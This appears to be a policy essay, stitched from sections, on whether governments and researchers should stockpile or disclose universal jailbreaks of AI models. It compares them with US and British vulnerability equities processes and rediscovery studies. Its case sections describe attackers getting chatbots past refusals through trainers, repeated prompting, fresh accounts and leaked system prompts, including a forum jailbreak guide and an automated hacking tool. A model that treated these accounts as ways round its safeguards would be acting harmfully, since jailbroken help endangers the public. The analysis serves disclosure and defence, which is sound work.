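Another argument for using flaws comes from the debate over encryption. In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Steven Bellovin and three colleagues preferred letting police wiretap through existing flaws to forcing companies to build new ones into their products. They also wanted police to report each flaw to the vendor as soon as they found it. Because people install patches slowly, police could expect a reported flaw to keep working against many suspects for a while.

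### The US equities process

The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process brings government agencies together to decide what to do with a flaw. "Equities" is government jargon for the agencies' interests in the decision. The process operated under secret rules for years before the White House released an unclassified charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) called this the first public explanation of how the government made these decisions.

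The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets a presumption that agencies will disclose the vulnerabilities they discover unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Anthropic quotes the government's view that responsible disclosure is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases.

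The Equities Review Board has no members from software companies. Its members come from ten departments and agencies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Justice's delegation includes the FBI, and Defense's includes the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA, one of the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret, also runs the secretariat, which handles the paperwork.

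A review has four steps:

1. An agency learns of a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. It notifies the secretariat and recommends either disclosing or restricting it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, experts from the agencies involved have seven business days to reach a consensus. If they can't, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
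4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to inform the vendor within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The agencies weigh four groups of factors: defence; the flaw's value for intelligence, police and military operations; the government's relations with industry; and its relations with other countries. They can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, limiting how the government uses it, or informing allies in secret.

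The most important exception covers flaws obtained from others. The charter allows agreements with foreign governments or private sellers to restrict what the United States may disclose. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid an outside party for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it had not bought the rights to the technical details, so it had nothing to submit for review. The exception gives agencies a reason to buy tools they would rather not disclose, and brokers a reason to sell the use of a flaw without explaining it.

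Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cybersecurity officials, had recommended in 2016 that the government stop agencies from signing such agreements. The charter kept the exception and has a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws escape review. The charter is also a policy document, so a president can change it without Congress.

### What the published figures show

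In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Vendors had fixed some of the other 9% before the NSA told them, and the agency withheld the rest for national security reasons.

That percentage leaves out flaws that never reached the review. It also doesn't show when flaws were disclosed, so an agency could use a flaw for years, disclose it when it was no longer needed, and count it among the 91%. It gives every flaw equal weight, even though the few that an agency keeps are likely to be the most powerful.

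The government released its first official count of disclosures for a single year much later. Kim Zetter reported in Zero Day that it had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in fiscal year 2023. Ten of them came from earlier years, which suggests that the yearly reconsideration sometimes changes the result. The published figure doesn't include how many flaws the government kept that year, so outsiders can't calculate what share of flaws it disclosed.

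Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the government held dozens of zero-days and added only a handful each year. Many experts had assumed it held hundreds or thousands. Even a stockpile of the size Healey estimated could do a great deal of damage if it included one flaw in a widely used product.

### Britain's process

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in November 2018. It also presumes that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies examines each flaw first. If the panel can't agree to disclose it, the case goes to an Equity Board that can include other departments. Officials reconsider at least once a year each flaw they keep secret. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ responsible for defence, chairs the committee that oversees the system.

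British officials consider whether anyone could fix the flaw, how much the government needs it, and how much harm keeping it could do. They exempt flaws that an ally has already put through a similar review. They also exempt flaws in software that the vendor no longer supports, on the grounds that disclosure would not lead to a patch. A government could make the same argument about jailbreaks of old open-weight models.

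Putting defenders in charge may help balance an intelligence agency's interest in keeping flaws secret. But the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which also carries out the hacking, so the decision still rests mostly with one organisation.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency kept the tool because it produced extraordinarily good intelligence.

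Then the NSA lost control of EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA tools in 2016. After the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, WannaCry, ransomware that used the tool to spread by itself, began locking computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw, and the White House estimated that it caused more than $10 billion in damage.

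*Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* (Henderson, 2017) presents the charter as part of the government's response. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) traces the demand for openness to the Shadow Brokers' first leaks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

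Defenders of the NSA reply that it did disclose the flaw, and that victims had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry. They blame the damage on slow patching and the NSA's poor security, not on its decision to keep the flaw. Even if the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, organisations that ignored the patch for two months might have been vulnerable to an attacker who studied the patch.

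The reply is partly right, but five more years would have let many organisations patch or replace their computers, and criminals would have had to build their own tool. The NSA was also able to warn Microsoft only because it discovered the theft in time. Peter Williams sold Trenchant's exploits over three years, so a government can't count on discovering a theft quickly. American agencies are still losing data. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports recent breaches at the CIA, the FBI and part of the Treasury.

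A jailbreak would be easier to steal than EternalBlue and easier to use. It may be a page of text that someone can photograph or remember, and it can work for people who know nothing about programming. But once the developer of a hosted model had a fix, it could apply it for every user at once, so nobody would remain exposed like the hospitals that hadn't installed the patch for EternalBlue. The worst outcome would be a leak that nobody noticed, because the developer would have no reason to look for the jailbreak and attackers could keep using it.

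### Laws that send vulnerabilities to the state

A government can also stockpile flaws by requiring companies to report them. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Under the same rules, researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, and may not share unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which had reported the Log4j flaw to the software's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

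The rules may help Chinese agencies protect the country's networks, but they also let the state learn about flaws before companies fix them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry's system shares reports with bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the law had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days. This is plausible but hard to prove, since these hackers have other ways to find flaws.

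The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower reporting duty, which was due to start on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability only if they learn that attackers are already exploiting it. They must send a warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. In 2023, dozens of security experts warned that these bodies would accumulate unpatched flaws that hackers could steal and governments could use for surveillance. Supporters can reply that attackers already have these flaws, so telling defenders about them adds less danger than it would under China's rules.

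Neither law fits jailbreaks well. China's law covers flaws in network products, and it is unclear whether a chatbot giving a forbidden answer counts as one. The European act covers products with digital elements but generally leaves out stand-alone online services, through which most people use the leading models. A government that wants to receive jailbreaks under either law might have to amend it first.

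### The American clearinghouse

The United States has chosen a voluntary system, the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Section 2(d) of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the department 30 days to set it up, in consultation with the NSA and other agencies. The White House (2026) said in July that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in flaws and deciding which to fix first.

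*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reported that by September Gold Eagle was operating through the CERT Coordination Center's case system. Participation was still voluntary, and companies could report ordinary flaws as before. The firm advised them to check their legal protection, because the 2015 law that shields companies sharing threat information was due to expire on 30 September 2026. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or helped to fix.

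Katie Moussouris told Geller that the coordination center didn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. She also called a central collection of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand software projects. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also urged the government to safeguard Gold Eagle before adversaries tested it (FDD, 2026).

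Gold Eagle exists to get flaws fixed, so it is nearly the opposite of a stockpile. But the order sets no rule on whether an agency may use a flaw while the vendor works on a patch. The NSA helped set up the clearinghouse and also breaks into foreign computers, so companies may want a written rule. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* argues that the clearinghouse will work only if companies trust it with the flaws they discover.

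The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, but the US government may learn of some unfixed ones without having to find or buy them. When the government let Anthropic restore access to Fable 5, the company promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test its new safeguards, and take part in the clearinghouse. Anthropic's post set no conditions on what agencies could do with a jailbreak before the company fixed it.

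### The charter's factors applied to a universal jailbreak

An agency might be able to keep a jailbreak without any equities review. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent may affect none of these. The charter also excludes misuse of a device's existing features to make it work in non-standard ways, which fairly describes many jailbreaks. The White House would have to amend the charter to make sure jailbreaks received a review.

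Suppose it did, and an American agency then found a universal jailbreak of a hosted American model. The board would first consider how widely people use the product and whether attackers would exploit the flaw. Both considerations favour disclosure, because the leading models have hundreds of millions of users, and criminals and at least one terrorist group have already shown an interest in jailbreaking them.

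The board would next consider what access an attacker needs. For many software flaws, the attacker must first get into a particular network, but a jailbreak may need only an ordinary account. The board would also ask whether exploiting the flaw is enough to cause harm. Usually it isn't, because somebody who gets instructions for a weapon still has to build it. This slightly favours keeping the jailbreak, though less so for cyberattacks, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself.

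The case for stockpiling a jailbreak could depend on how likely somebody else is to find it. British government testers took six hours to find one in GPT-5.5, which suggests that a stockpiled jailbreak might not stay secret for long. But those testers were skilled and had special access, so their results are a poor guide to what criminals can do.

A jailbreak's severity depends on what it unlocks and how far that goes beyond existing tools. A stockpiled jailbreak can lose its value without anyone fixing it, because other models catch up. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical model that someone jailbreaks to find the Log4j flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest severity rating.

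For a flaw in ordinary software, the board also has to consider whether attackers will learn from the patch and whether enough people will install it. These are the best defensive reasons for keeping a flaw secret, but they mostly disappear with a hosted model, because there is no patch to distribute. The compromise that Bellovin and colleagues proposed would no longer work either, because police who reported a jailbreak could lose the use of it the same day.

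Under the charter, agencies also ask whether users can protect themselves without a patch and whether the vendor is likely to produce one. People at risk from a jailbreak of a hosted model can't protect themselves, so they have no protection if the government keeps the jailbreak secret. Telling the developer achieves less if it probably can't fix the jailbreak. But a private warning would still let the developer watch for the jailbreak and suspend accounts that use it, without revealing anything to attackers.

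Detection may be the strongest reason to disclose. An agency that keeps a software flaw secret can sometimes watch networks for signs that somebody else is exploiting it, and reconsider if it sees any. But the developer of a hosted model holds the records of what users ask, so the agency would have trouble learning that a terrorist group had found the same jailbreak unless it told the developer what to look for.

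The argument for keeping a jailbreak secret is its value for government operations. An agency might use it to get help with an attack or to learn what a hostile group could get from the model. It could still learn what the group could get after telling the developer, as government testers do. Police can seek a suspect's chatbot conversations without a jailbreak, by asking a court to order the developer to hand them over. An agency would have a better argument for secrecy if it had learned of the jailbreak by spying on the people using it, since a sudden fix could reveal the source. Even then, the charter lets the government warn a vendor indirectly.

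Relations with industry also favour disclosure, more strongly than they do for most software. Under section 3 of the June order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said that the government's approach depends on its relationship with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). If an agency used this access to collect and keep jailbreaks, a developer that found out could stop cooperating. Allies would also have reason to object, because their citizens face the same danger and their own testers report what they find.

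The chance of rediscovery is uncertain, but nearly all the other main factors favour telling the developer. The agency's best remaining argument is that it needs the model's full abilities and can't get them any other way.

### Less guarded access, and other countries' models

American agencies can often get those abilities without jailbreaking the public version. Anthropic offers trusted partners the less guarded Mythos 5, and CPO Magazine cites reports that the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have used a Mythos model to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. An agency with this kind of access also gets technical support and doesn't have to worry that the next update will end its access.

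However, access can depend on politics. CPO Magazine also notes that Anthropic was on a federal blacklist at the time. An agency that had fallen out with a developer, or wanted help the developer refused to give, might see a jailbreak as a substitute. It would be a poor one because the agency's requests would still run on the developer's servers, where monitoring could expose both the jailbreak and the operation. For secret work, an agency would usually do better to retrain an open-weight model on its own computers.

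A jailbreak of a foreign model is more useful, because the agency can't expect the developer's help. The agency could use one to test what a rival's best model can do without its safeguards. A jailbreak could also be useful if the rival's officials or soldiers relied on the model and the agency could send requests to their system. But using a model hosted by a foreign company to plan an operation would mean sending that company the plans. An agency could also study many of the best Chinese models without a jailbreak, because they are available to download.

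A jailbreak of an American model is most useful to governments that can't otherwise get less guarded access to such models. This largely reverses the argument about disarmament, because the United States hardly needs the jailbreak, and reporting it may deprive a rival that needs it badly.

The choice is harder when the vulnerable model belongs to a rival country's company. A warning to a Chinese developer might also reach the Chinese state, which could use the jailbreak or learn how American agencies test models. Silence would leave the model open to anyone else who finds the jailbreak, including people who want help attacking Americans. The board could try a compromise, such as having a private researcher or the CERT Coordination Center pass on the warning, as the center did with DeepSeek in 2025.

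## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Supporters of full disclosure think publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers, while supporters of confidentiality think the opposite. Either group can be right, depending on the flaw. Two academic models, neither of them about jailbreaks, help identify which flaws are safe to publish.

### Two models of disclosure

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire starts from two slogans. Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, but a slogan from the Second World War warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire thinks each is right in some circumstances, because disclosure has two separate effects. It can show attackers a weakness they would have missed, and it can alert defenders or teach them how to fix the problem. Since each effect can be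 large or small, there are four cases:

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell selected defenders | Military and intelligence: keep it secret |

Swire also explains why secrecy often works worse for computers than for armies. A hidden defence is most useful against the first attack. Hackers can attack a firewall or a popular program many times with little effort and learn from each failure, so they will probably find what the defender was hiding. Publication helps defenders most when many outsiders have to protect themselves and nobody can warn them without also informing attackers, or order them to install a fix.

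The open-source argument for publication assumes that attackers already know about the flaw. Swire compares this assumption to the theory that share prices reflect everything anybody knows, including secrets. A reply on the blog Shostack + Friends divides information into public, restricted and underground markets. This division is useful for jailbreaks because a technique can be common knowledge on one criminal forum but unknown to a terrorist group.

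Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to AI research. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, and noticed that both sides of that dispute borrowed arguments from software security. In software, they argue, publication often favours defence because vendors can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch fully removes the flaw. Many misuses of AI have no such remedy. For example, criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

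In their model, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Ready-made attack code widens this zone to include people with very little skill, and the usable text of a jailbreak does much the same.

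Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence of publication that another research group would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This counts against one of the defences Zou and colleagues gave for their 2023 jailbreak paper, that similar methods had appeared in the literature. Zou and colleagues also argued that a determined team would have found the method anyway. That argument still counts in Shevlane and Dafoe's model if the team would misuse the method.

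### A hosted model and a downloaded one

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix a universal jailbreak centrally after a private report. Shevlane and Dafoe count a central fix as a point in favour of disclosure because it reaches everyone quickly, but this fix doesn't depend on publication. Publication adds only benefits such as pressure on a slow developer and a warning to companies the finder didn't think to contact.

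Swire's conditions also favour a private report here. The finder can warn the developer, who is the main defender, without telling anyone else, and the developer has the authority to change the model for every user. The best argument against a private report is that attackers can keep probing a hosted model. Developers can make this harder by suspending accounts, but attackers can open new ones and continue. Secrecy therefore gives the developer time to work on a fix, but little lasting protection if the developer does nothing.

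Before a jailbreak is fixed, publishing its text fits Swire's military case, or his information-sharing case if other developers also need the text. After a thorough fix, publication is closer to his public-domain case, because attackers can do little with the text.

Publication helps defenders much less if the jailbreak works on a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't change those copies. Attackers may also gain less. Davies reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, so a published jailbreak mainly helps people who can't retrain a model or get a retrained copy. Publishing a jailbreak of a downloadable model is probably less dangerous than publishing an unfixed one for a stronger hosted model, but any danger it creates will last as long as people use the downloaded copies. If the same technique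 works on both, the finder should worry mostly about the hosted model.

### Uplift and the severity scale

A jailbreak helps attackers to the extent that it lets them do more than they could with their other tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) measures this uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. A criminal who already knows how to break into companies can still gain uplift from a model that lets them break into more at once.

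Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google call uplift "capability gain" in their draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The other three axes are breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability (how easily an attacker can obtain the technique). Jailbreaks get the top score for capability gain if they produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, and if misuse of the results would have severe consequences. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill in using AI models an attacker needs, not on hacking expertise.

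The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, reviewers assign CJS-0, however broad or well known the jailbreak is.

Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a jailbreak above its calculated level. A single output may be dangerous enough to justify it, such as details of a new critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may be unable to mitigate the jailbreak soon. Or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with other unfixed problems.

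Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, shows how much a jailbreak's rating depends on other tools. The jailbroken model behaves the same way in December 2021 and today, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0. This approach makes sense for measuring current danger, but it gives a developer some room to choose which tools to compare its model with. Anthropic relied on a comparison with weaker models to defend Fable 5.

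A jailbreak's severity depends partly on how easy it is to discover, and publication makes it easier to discover, so a developer can't decide whether publication is safe just by looking up the jailbreak's severity. The developer could score the jailbreak twice, once as a secret and once as if it were public, and use the difference to roughly estimate how much danger publication would add.

The draft also doesn't make clear how to score a jailbreak that is easy to find but that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets the full discoverability score, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The full score seems right when both apply, since the reporter's silence offers little protection if others can find the technique in an afternoon.

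Even a perfect version of the scale would cover only half of Swire's table, because none of the scale's axes measures what other developers, researchers or customers might learn from publication.

### Attackers who have used jailbreaks

Attackers use jailbreaks, but it is much harder to show that they got them from a publication. The best-documented terrorist case comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that former members said both main factions had set up specialist AI units and used chatbots to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosives. When a chatbot refused, trained users worked around the restriction, asked their outside trainers for help or switched accounts.

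The trainers were foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, who visited the camps between 2023 and 2025. One former commander described a session at which dozens of members watched a big screen while visitors they called "the white guys" taught them to use chatbots (Chow 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). The jailbreaks therefore reached Boko Haram through personal contact, but it is unknown whether the trainers had copied them from social media, developed them or got them from other militants.

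Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members described larger explosions and better use of small units, but not all of AI's advice was good. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. Juelich found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

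The hacker known as Trim provides the clearest link among Russian-speaking criminals between a published jailbreak and a criminal market. Maor (2026) describes in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* how Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum on 13 March 2026 and posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus. Another member confirmed with technical details that the methods worked. On 21 June, Trim returned with an automated hacking tool built on Opus 4.8 and offered free access to the first fifty testers. The guide was a kind of full disclosure to other criminals. Trim presented the methods as learned from experience and did not credit a researcher's paper.

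The tool may be based partly on a leaked prompt. Trim said it used a modified version of Fable 5's system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user types anything. VPN Central reported that Pliny had posted what was allegedly this prompt soon after the model's launch, and ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking forum member who claimed to have extracted it within a day. Either could have been Trim's source, but nobody has shown that one was. Maor considers the leak enormously significant because attackers can see exactly which rules to work around. Anthropic doesn't treat the exposure of system prompts as a security risk and publishes its own. Its view seems more plausible here, since separate classifiers provide much of Fable 5's protection and Trim's tool ran on a different model.

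Another Russian speaker, known as bandcampro, apparently didn't need a published jailbreak. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* draws on files he accidentally left exposed. Over a series of conversations, he got Google's Gemini to drop its objections, then used it to pose as an American patriot on a channel with about 17,000 subscribers, manage servers and guess passwords. He broke into 29 website administrators' accounts and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets, but apparently made little money. Gemini mainly saved labour, letting a low-skilled man do work that would previously have taken a team.

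In other cases, attackers also seem to have relied on persistence. HEAL Security's *Hacker Jailbreaks Claude AI to Write Exploit Code and Steal Government Data* describes a hacker who got past Claude's safeguards with repeated prompts and stole data from Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and early January 2026. Some attackers may not need a jailbreak. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites tests from February 2026 in which ordinary conversation often produced dangerous answers about weapons.

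These cases are weak evidence that attackers can manage without researchers' publications. Investigators usually see what an attacker typed, but not where the idea came from. They are also more likely to learn about careless attackers than careful ones.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. An attacker could have tried the same combinations. But the approach found none in the other two models, whose developers may have used the same publications to strengthen their safeguards. Publication may therefore have helped attackers against some companies while helping other companies defend themselves.

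Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models. If open-weight models met all their needs, fewer of them would use closed ones, so jailbreaks of closed models probably offer some uplift. However, the sample included people using Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so it may undercount hackers who run models on their own computers.

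### Before and after publication

Software researchers have tested the effect of publishing flaws by comparing attacks before and after disclosure. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at the security company Symantec, used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Some attackers had therefore known about the flaws for months, as supporters of publication would expect, but far more began exploiting them after disclosure.

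*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Disclosure also helped defenders. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that it made vendors about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

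None of the reports on Boko Haram, Trim or bandcampro makes this kind of comparison for a jailbreak. The software results are a reason to expect more attempts after publication, but they don't show how much harm would follow. A software exploit often gives the attacker immediate access to a victim's computer, while someone with a jailbreak still has to ask for something dangerous, get a correct answer and use it.

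Developers of hosted models could do much of the missing research. Anthropic listed offline monitoring and threat intelligence among its safeguards in 2025, so it may already hold suitable records. A developer could search its records for a technique in the weeks before and after somebody published it, count how many accounts tried it and how many succeeded, and note what they asked for. It could then compare the results with those for similar jailbreaks that finders reported at about the same time but did not publish. Without that comparison, the effect of a new model's launch or a burst of news coverage could be mistaken for an effect of publication.

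To judge whether publishing a jailbreak helped attackers, the model's developer would need to know what people used it for, as well as how often they tried it. Suppose 10 accounts used the technique in the week before publication and 5,000 used it in the week after. If nearly all the new users asked one famous test question and stopped, publication mostly attracted curious people. But if 50 of them went on to ask for help with real attacks, and had never managed to get it before, that would be strong evidence against publishing. The developer would also have to look for earlier attempts under different wording, because the attackers who knew the technique first are the most likely to have disguised it.

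Measuring how much publication helps defenders would require records from several companies showing whether they learned of the jailbreak from the publication and how soon they acted. An outside body such as AISI would be better placed than a developer to run the study, because a developer has an interest in finding that publication is harmful.

Downloaded models leave no central records, so researchers would have to rely on seized computers, exposed chat logs and interviews. Juelich's interviews show that former fighters will talk about their training. The trainers could best explain where the jailbreaks came from.

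## Whether others will find the same jailbreak

Some attackers seem to have worked out their jailbreaks without reading anyone's publication. The more often that happens, the less a finder achieves by keeping a jailbreak secret. Software researchers call it rediscovery when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else has already found, and they have tried to measure how common it is.

If others will soon find the same jailbreak, the cases for confidentiality and stockpiling are weaker, a long embargo is riskier, and buyers will pay less for it. The case for full disclosure is stronger, because attackers would learn little that they wouldn't soon have found themselves.

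### Studies of software flaws

The figures most favourable to secrecy come from RAND, an American research organisation. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined more than 200 zero-days from a vulnerability research group's private collection and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk for the first 90 days at less than 1%.

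The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. SiliconANGLE (2017) reports that a quarter became public within 1.51 years, while another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. But Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, which sells exploits, as putting the average at about one year and the maximum at three.

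Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery in vendors' records. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it before it became public. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% in Chrome (195 of 1,798), 14% in Firefox, 21.9% in Android (77 of 352) and 3.5% in OpenSSL (two of 57).

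These are corrected figures. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported 15% to 20%, based on the first version of the paper. The researchers then found that many of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's automated testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

Andy Ozment had used a similar method in 2005. According to Herr and colleagues, he counted how often Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder, and got a rate of just under 8%. In 2013 another team calculated 4.6% for Chrome, less than half the later figure for the same browser.

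The estimates differ partly because each study had data on different flaws. RAND's flaws came from professionals, who presumably looked for ones that others would miss, and RAND counted a rediscovery only if it became public. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one of the same flaws and also kept it secret, RAND would not have known. Yet Lawfare points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about secret rediscovery by adversaries.

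Herr and colleagues had data only on flaws that somebody had reported to the vendor. Many people search popular browsers and phones, often with the same tools, so they tend to find the same flaws, which raises the study's estimate of the rediscovery rate. But people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public, so the researchers couldn't count later rediscoveries, which lowers the estimate. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, should receive still more duplicate reports, because a bounty draws many people to one product and they start with the easiest flaws. Those duplicates would be a poor guide to how often people rediscover the harder flaws that governments keep.

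The Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools offers a little evidence about an actual government collection. Herr and colleagues note that the leak included five serious vulnerabilities, one of which somebody else had already discovered. That is 20%, but the sample is tiny and may not be typical of what the NSA held.

All these rates are probably too low for 2026, because AI models now search for software flaws too. OpenAI and Wiz independently found the PHP problem within ten weeks of Calif's report.

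### How long a secret lasts

If others have a chance *r* of finding a flaw in any one year, the chance that it stays secret for *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table shows this chance for three yearly rates. The first column of results covers 77 days, the time between OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still secret after 77 days | After 1 year | After 3 years |
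|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 99% | 94% | 83% |
| 12.7% | 97% | 87% | 67% |
| 20% | 95% | 80% | 51% |

Somebody is much more likely to rediscover at least one flaw in a collection than a particular single flaw. If an agency held 50 flaws, each with an independent 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year, there would be about a 95% chance that somebody would find at least one of them in that time.

The formula also assumes a constant risk, which doesn't fit the data. At 5.7% a year, about 92% of RAND's flaws should have lasted a year and a half, but only about three-quarters did. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. For Android, this means roughly 13% of flaws had a second finder in the first month, while a constant yearly rate of 21.9% would predict about 2%.

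This matters a lot for jailbreaks because developers replace their models often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, the card for GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra had a card by September. Going by the table, a finder could expect a jailbreak to stay secret until the model it works on is replaced, even at the highest rate. But many people start testing a new model as soon as it comes out, so most of the risk that someone else will find the same jailbreak probably falls in the first weeks.

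A new model doesn't always stop old jailbreaks from working. A public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on a newer one, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer worked. If someone finds a jailbreak and keeps quiet until the next release, it might still work for them and for anyone else who has found it.

### The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak

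The time others need to find a jailbreak is more usefully measured in hours of skilled work than in years. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse in 10 minutes. The second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack.

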